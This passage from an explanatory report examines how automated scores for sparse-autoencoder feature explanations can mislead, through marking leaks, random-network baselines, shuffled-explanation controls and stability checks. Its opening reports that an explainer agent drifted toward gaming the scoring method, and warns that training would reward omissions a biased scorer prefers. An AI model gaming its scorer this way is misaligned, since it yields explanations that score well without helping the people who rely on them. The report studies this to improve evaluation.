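A simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several strategies and keeping the highest-scoring result. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that every approach they tried drifted toward "gaming the scoring method".

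Some of the gains such a search finds are due to chance. If the agent tested 45 equally good phrasings for detection, each on 100 fresh passages of each kind, the best would score 6 or 7 points above their true average by chance, so a gain of 2 percent would not show that a phrasing was better. Testing every phrasing on the same passages would make the scores steadier, but the agent would then be fitting its wording to those passages.

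Scoring the final explanation on new passages would remove this kind of error, but not a consistent bias in the scorer. If Haiku does better with "The phrase 'so far'" than with the fuller version, it will do so on any passages, and an explainer rewarded by Haiku will learn to leave out "thus far" and "to date". The agent drifted toward such omissions through changes to its instructions and its own trial and error, without any training of its weights. Reinforcement learning would reward the same omissions over many thousands of explanations.

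The correlation of 0.69 is little reassurance here, because it was measured on explanations that nobody had optimized for the score. Training could produce explanations unlike any of those 81, including some that score well but don't help people. Anyone who trains an explainer this way would need to collect new human ratings of the explanations it writes after training, and to compare several explanations of the same feature. One practitioner Hossain and colleagues interviewed for *ExCritique* said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it." That rule is reasonable for explanations the person has checked, but after training the score is applied to different ones.

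## Checking that a score depends on the explanation

An automated score can agree with human ratings and still depend little on the explanation. The scorer also receives the test items, which may be enough to infer the answers. The unit may also be easy to describe even though it has nothing to do with what the network learned. Researchers check for these problems with controls that should score badly, such as an explanation of the wrong feature or a network with random weights.

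### Counting the marks

Chen tested a rule on fuzzing, where the scorer judges marked tokens. The rule counts the marked tokens in each passage and ignores both the explanation and the words. The items came from 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen SAE features of GPT-2 small. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the same runs.

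The rule works because Neuronpedia's software marks the two kinds of passage differently. In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 of the passage's maximum. A non-activating passage has no such tokens, so the software marks some at random. It marks as many as the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up, counting tokens below the 0.3 cutoff. Non-activating passages therefore have more marks on average, 3.6 against 1.9. Within a run, they also all have the same number of marks, so the rule is to answer "no" whenever a passage has exactly that number. In one run, each of the 5 non-activating passages had two marks and each of the 20 activating ones had one, so the rule classified all 25 correctly.

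Chen helped the rule by supplying the number of marks on the non-activating passages. A second rule, which doesn't use that number, answers "no" to the passages with the most marks in each run, and it still reached 0.905. Chen found this second rule after seeing the data, but then fixed it before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, its lead of 0.837 to 0.794 was too uncertain to mean much. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them. The rebuilt marks are very probably right, since a public version of the scoring code produced the same marks and the stored order of the items.

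Delphi, the library from EleutherAI, has a similar leak. With its default settings, it always marks the 25th token of a 32-token non-activating passage. Only about 4 percent of activating passages have a mark there, so checking that position gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

OpenAI's test sets for simulation give something away too. Each set lists the five passages that activated the neuron most strongly, followed by random ones. Predicting 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's predictions from the explanations averaged 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this trick. But a correlation over all tokens together evidently gives a lot of credit for knowing which passages are active, even to a simulator that can't tell which tokens are. Chen separates these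 two kinds of knowledge with the identity

$$r = r_b\,\eta\,\hat{\eta} + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}$$

where $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted averages of the passages, and $r_w$ is the correlation over tokens after subtracting those averages. The shares of the variation that lie between passages are $\eta^2$ for the true activations and $\hat{\eta}^2$ for the predicted ones. A simulator that knew each passage's true average and nothing about its tokens would have $r_b = \hat{\eta} = 1$ and would score $\eta$. For these neurons that would be 0.288 on average, well above GPT-4.

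### What happens without the leak

The marks give away the answers, but a language model might not use them. To test this, Chen re-marked the non-activating passages with the same pattern of marks as the activating ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is what guessing would give. Llama 3.1 70B's score, 0.861 on the original items, changed by −0.001 (confidence interval −0.005 to 0.003), so the model had apparently been judging the words rather than the marks.

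Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used a different clue. The passages in these runs are 17 tokens long with the strongest activation in the middle, so the middle token of an activating passage is nearly always marked. When that mark was missing, Gemini accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often, while Llama's acceptance rate fell by only 4 points, which could be chance. If passages with an off-center peak were simply harder to judge, Llama should have struggled with them as well.

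The published comparison that Chen could rescore also did not change much. Two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B had fuzzing scores 0.03 apart, and removing the leak changed that difference by only 0.004. In another test, Chen ranked 49 features using Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The ranking on the stored passages correlated at 0.73 with the ranking on new passages that did not put the peak in the middle. So published rankings have not been shown to be wrong, but this isn't strong evidence that they are right, because the test was insensitive. When Chen deliberately planted the clue in half the features, the test detected no harm in any of 200 attempts.

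Changing the test seems to affect the scores more than the ranking they produce. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores dropped significantly when the test used only random passages instead of also including those with the strongest activations, but SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives.

Leaky items are a greater concern when a scorer is trained on them. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens would be active in the stored passages, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83 percent as much.

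### Shuffled explanations

A more direct control is to give the scorer the explanation of a different feature. If the score hardly changes, the explanation wasn't contributing much. Chen did this on the new passages, which were 64 tokens long and cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in them. Jev's predicted activations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true ones when it was given the right explanations, and 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled. The right explanation scored higher than the shuffled one for 46 of the 49 features. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average correlations were 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

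Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if the right explanation beats the best rule that works without any explanation, and a shuffled explanation does not. Jev's average score on the stored passages, for example, does not meet the first condition. It was 0.478 with the right explanations, but predicting activation on the middle token alone gives more than 0.7. An evaluator could not tell from Jev's score on those passages how much the explanations had helped.

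This test is still easy to pass, because an explanation taken from a random feature will usually be about something else. For the "don't stop" feature, even the overly broad explanation "the word *stop*" would easily beat a shuffled one.

Chen recommends four checks for anyone who publishes such scores:

- Report the score of the best explanation-free rule on the same items.
- Cut passages at random positions, and keep the special token that marks the beginning of the text. Leaving it out badly distorts GPT-2's activations.
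- Give non-activating passages the same pattern of marks as activating ones.
- For simulation, report the within-passage correlation, $r_w$, alongside the overall score.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still describe something trivial. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score 100 features from each SAE.

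For the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped at every layer tested. They differed more for the smallest model. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word looked different each time it appeared. Features from this control scored near chance, which shows that the test can detect when features have nothing to explain.

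Their examples suggest what the features of a random network respond to. One is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A random network still turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, so some direction in its activations will pick out "Stark" without any training. (Llama's explanation of this feature was poor. It described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.)

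A defender of SAEs could reply that these features are real. Text is full of things that are rare and distinct, such as particular words, and a random network passes this structure on. Suppose the input to a layer is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ lists which of many possible things are present, most of them absent, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

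$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

so the same few things are present and only their directions have changed. Heap and colleagues take this possibility seriously. In toy experiments, they also found signs that random networks can make such structure more pronounced, and they leave open which effect matters more in language models.

The reply seems largely correct, and it limits what the control can show. "The word *Stark*" would be a true explanation of that feature and deserve a high score. But a high average score would not be evidence that an SAE had found something the network learned during training.

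Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does separate trained models from random ones. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random models. Random models could get high scores for features that respond to a single token, but explanations usually scored worse the more tokens a feature responded to. Some features of trained models were spread over many tokens and still had good explanations. An evaluator who wants evidence of learning should probably look at those features instead of the overall average.

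### Random directions in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but made part of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the directions it uses to rebuild the activation. In their main baseline, the directions start at random and have to stay close to where they started. They compared it with ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B:

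| Test | Ordinary SAE | Nearly random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained in reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Detection accuracy of explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept, such as sentiment, with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damning than they look, because the "nearly random" directions can still move a lot. Each direction can move until its cosine similarity to its starting point is 0.8. By then it could have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept it was originally unrelated to. With the directions completely fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6.

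Detection accuracy also depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder could learn in the main baseline. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. Detection therefore responded when the activation patterns were random, but it couldn't show whether the SAE had found the right directions.

A test on artificial data makes this problem clearer, because the right directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 chosen directions and trained four types of SAE on them. In the simplest version, three types explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (3 of the 3,200 for one type), while the fourth recovered nearly all of them. In a more realistic version, where some directions appeared much more often than others, the same three types recovered 7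 to 9 percent and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

### Repeating the evaluation

A score should also stay roughly the same when someone repeats the evaluation. Van der Ben and colleagues found that individual features' scores changed a lot from one sample of text to another. They also estimated how much of the overall variation came from each choice. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent. For detection on Apertus-8B, the source of the text accounted for 50 percent and the type of SAE for 11 percent. These figures are approximate and come from one scorer model and one layer of each network.

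The measured difference between two types of SAE can also depend on the test used. On Pythia, one pair of SAE types differed by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation but only 0.01 in fuzzing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that it is difficult to show statistically significant differences between types using automated scores.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check that researchers can run before comparing scores:

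1. Repeat the whole evaluation several times, changing only the random draw of examples.
2. Compute the intraclass correlation of the features' scores across the runs. Below 0.5, the scores are unreliable.
3. List the top features from each run, and measure how much two lists $A$ and $B$ overlap using $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. If the overlap is less than twice what chance would give, the choice of features is close to a lottery.

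Simulation, detection and fuzzing all fall below 0.5 on both networks when the draw changes. But the overlap threshold is very easy to pass. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, so two lists pass if they share a single feature. Someone choosing ten features to work with would need far more agreement than that.

Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores could change substantially while the explanations remained alike, so similar explanations do not establish that the scores are stable. They also suggest that papers report the text used, the number of examples and how they were selected, the number of draws, the explainer model, and at least one measure of stability.

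A stable score can still be wrong. Chen points out that a leak present in every run adds no variation, so repeating the evaluation will never reveal it.

### Scoring a feature without explaining it

Paulo and Belrose use a test without explanations, called *intruder detection*, to tell a bad feature from a bad explainer. A person or model sees five short passages with some tokens marked and has to pick the intruder, the one passage that does not activate the feature. The other four activate it at a similar strength. If the feature follows a recognizable pattern, the intruder should stand out. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

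They tried this themselves on 56 SAE features from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and were right 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent of the time for the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the intruder less often than they did, but it tended to do well on the same features, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

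An evaluator can combine this test with an ordinary explanation score. If the intruder is easy to spot but the explanation scores badly, the explainer is probably at fault, or the pattern is easier for people to recognize than to describe. If both scores are low, a better explainer may not help. Paulo and Belrose also looked for features that respond to different things when weakly active, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. They used five passages that all activated the feature, one much more weakly than the rest. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak passage among the strongest ones 51 percent of the time, so many features seem to respond to different things at different strengths.

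They also tested a method that takes very little computation, which uses a small model to measure whether activating passages resemble one another more than they resemble other text. Its correlation with the human results was only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude.

Intruder detection may also leak the answer through its marks. The software marks random tokens in the intruder, so those marks may be scattered while the marks in the other passages are grouped together. In Chen's fuzzing data for GPT-2, a rule that checked whether a passage's marks formed a single block had a balanced accuracy of 0.924. The same rule is worth trying on intruder detection. The test also can't show that a network learned anything, since the "Stark" feature from a random network would be easy to recognize.

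### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis of the time, activity in parts of its brain appeared to track the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis tested a very large number of locations without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives.

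The simplest alternative is that the same method would have found an equally good explanation in a network with random weights. To test this, a researcher chooses a number $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, such as its accuracy on held-out text, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then randomizes the weights, runs the entire method again, and repeats this $B$ times. The p-value is

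$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \text{ at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none does as well as the trained one, and 2/21, or about 0.095, if one does. For SAE explanations, each random network would need its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours each to train on a single GPU, so training 20 would take about 240 hours.

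*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to *probes*, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive or negative much better than guessing would. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers significantly outperformed probes on the random copies.

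This comparison also addresses the objection that random networks pass on structure from their input. Much of the information about a word's part of speech is in the word itself and remains after random layers have processed it, so a trained layer should get credit only for what it adds. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They explained about 45 percent of the variation using Pythia-160M's input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38 percent. The final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so Pythia had learned something about geography beyond what was in the embeddings.

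Comparisons with random networks cannot always show which explanation is right, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. Suppose a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either contains a 1. Deleting B changes nothing, so a researcher could conclude that A carries the answer. Another researcher could delete A and conclude that B does. Both explanations fit perfectly and are equally simple, so researchers can't use simplicity to choose between them. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 turns the output to 1, which shows that B doesn't carry the answer alone, and the same experiment on B shows that A doesn't either. In a large network, the redundant path may matter only on certain inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which experiments will reveal it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends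 reporting every explanation that fits until researchers find such an experiment.
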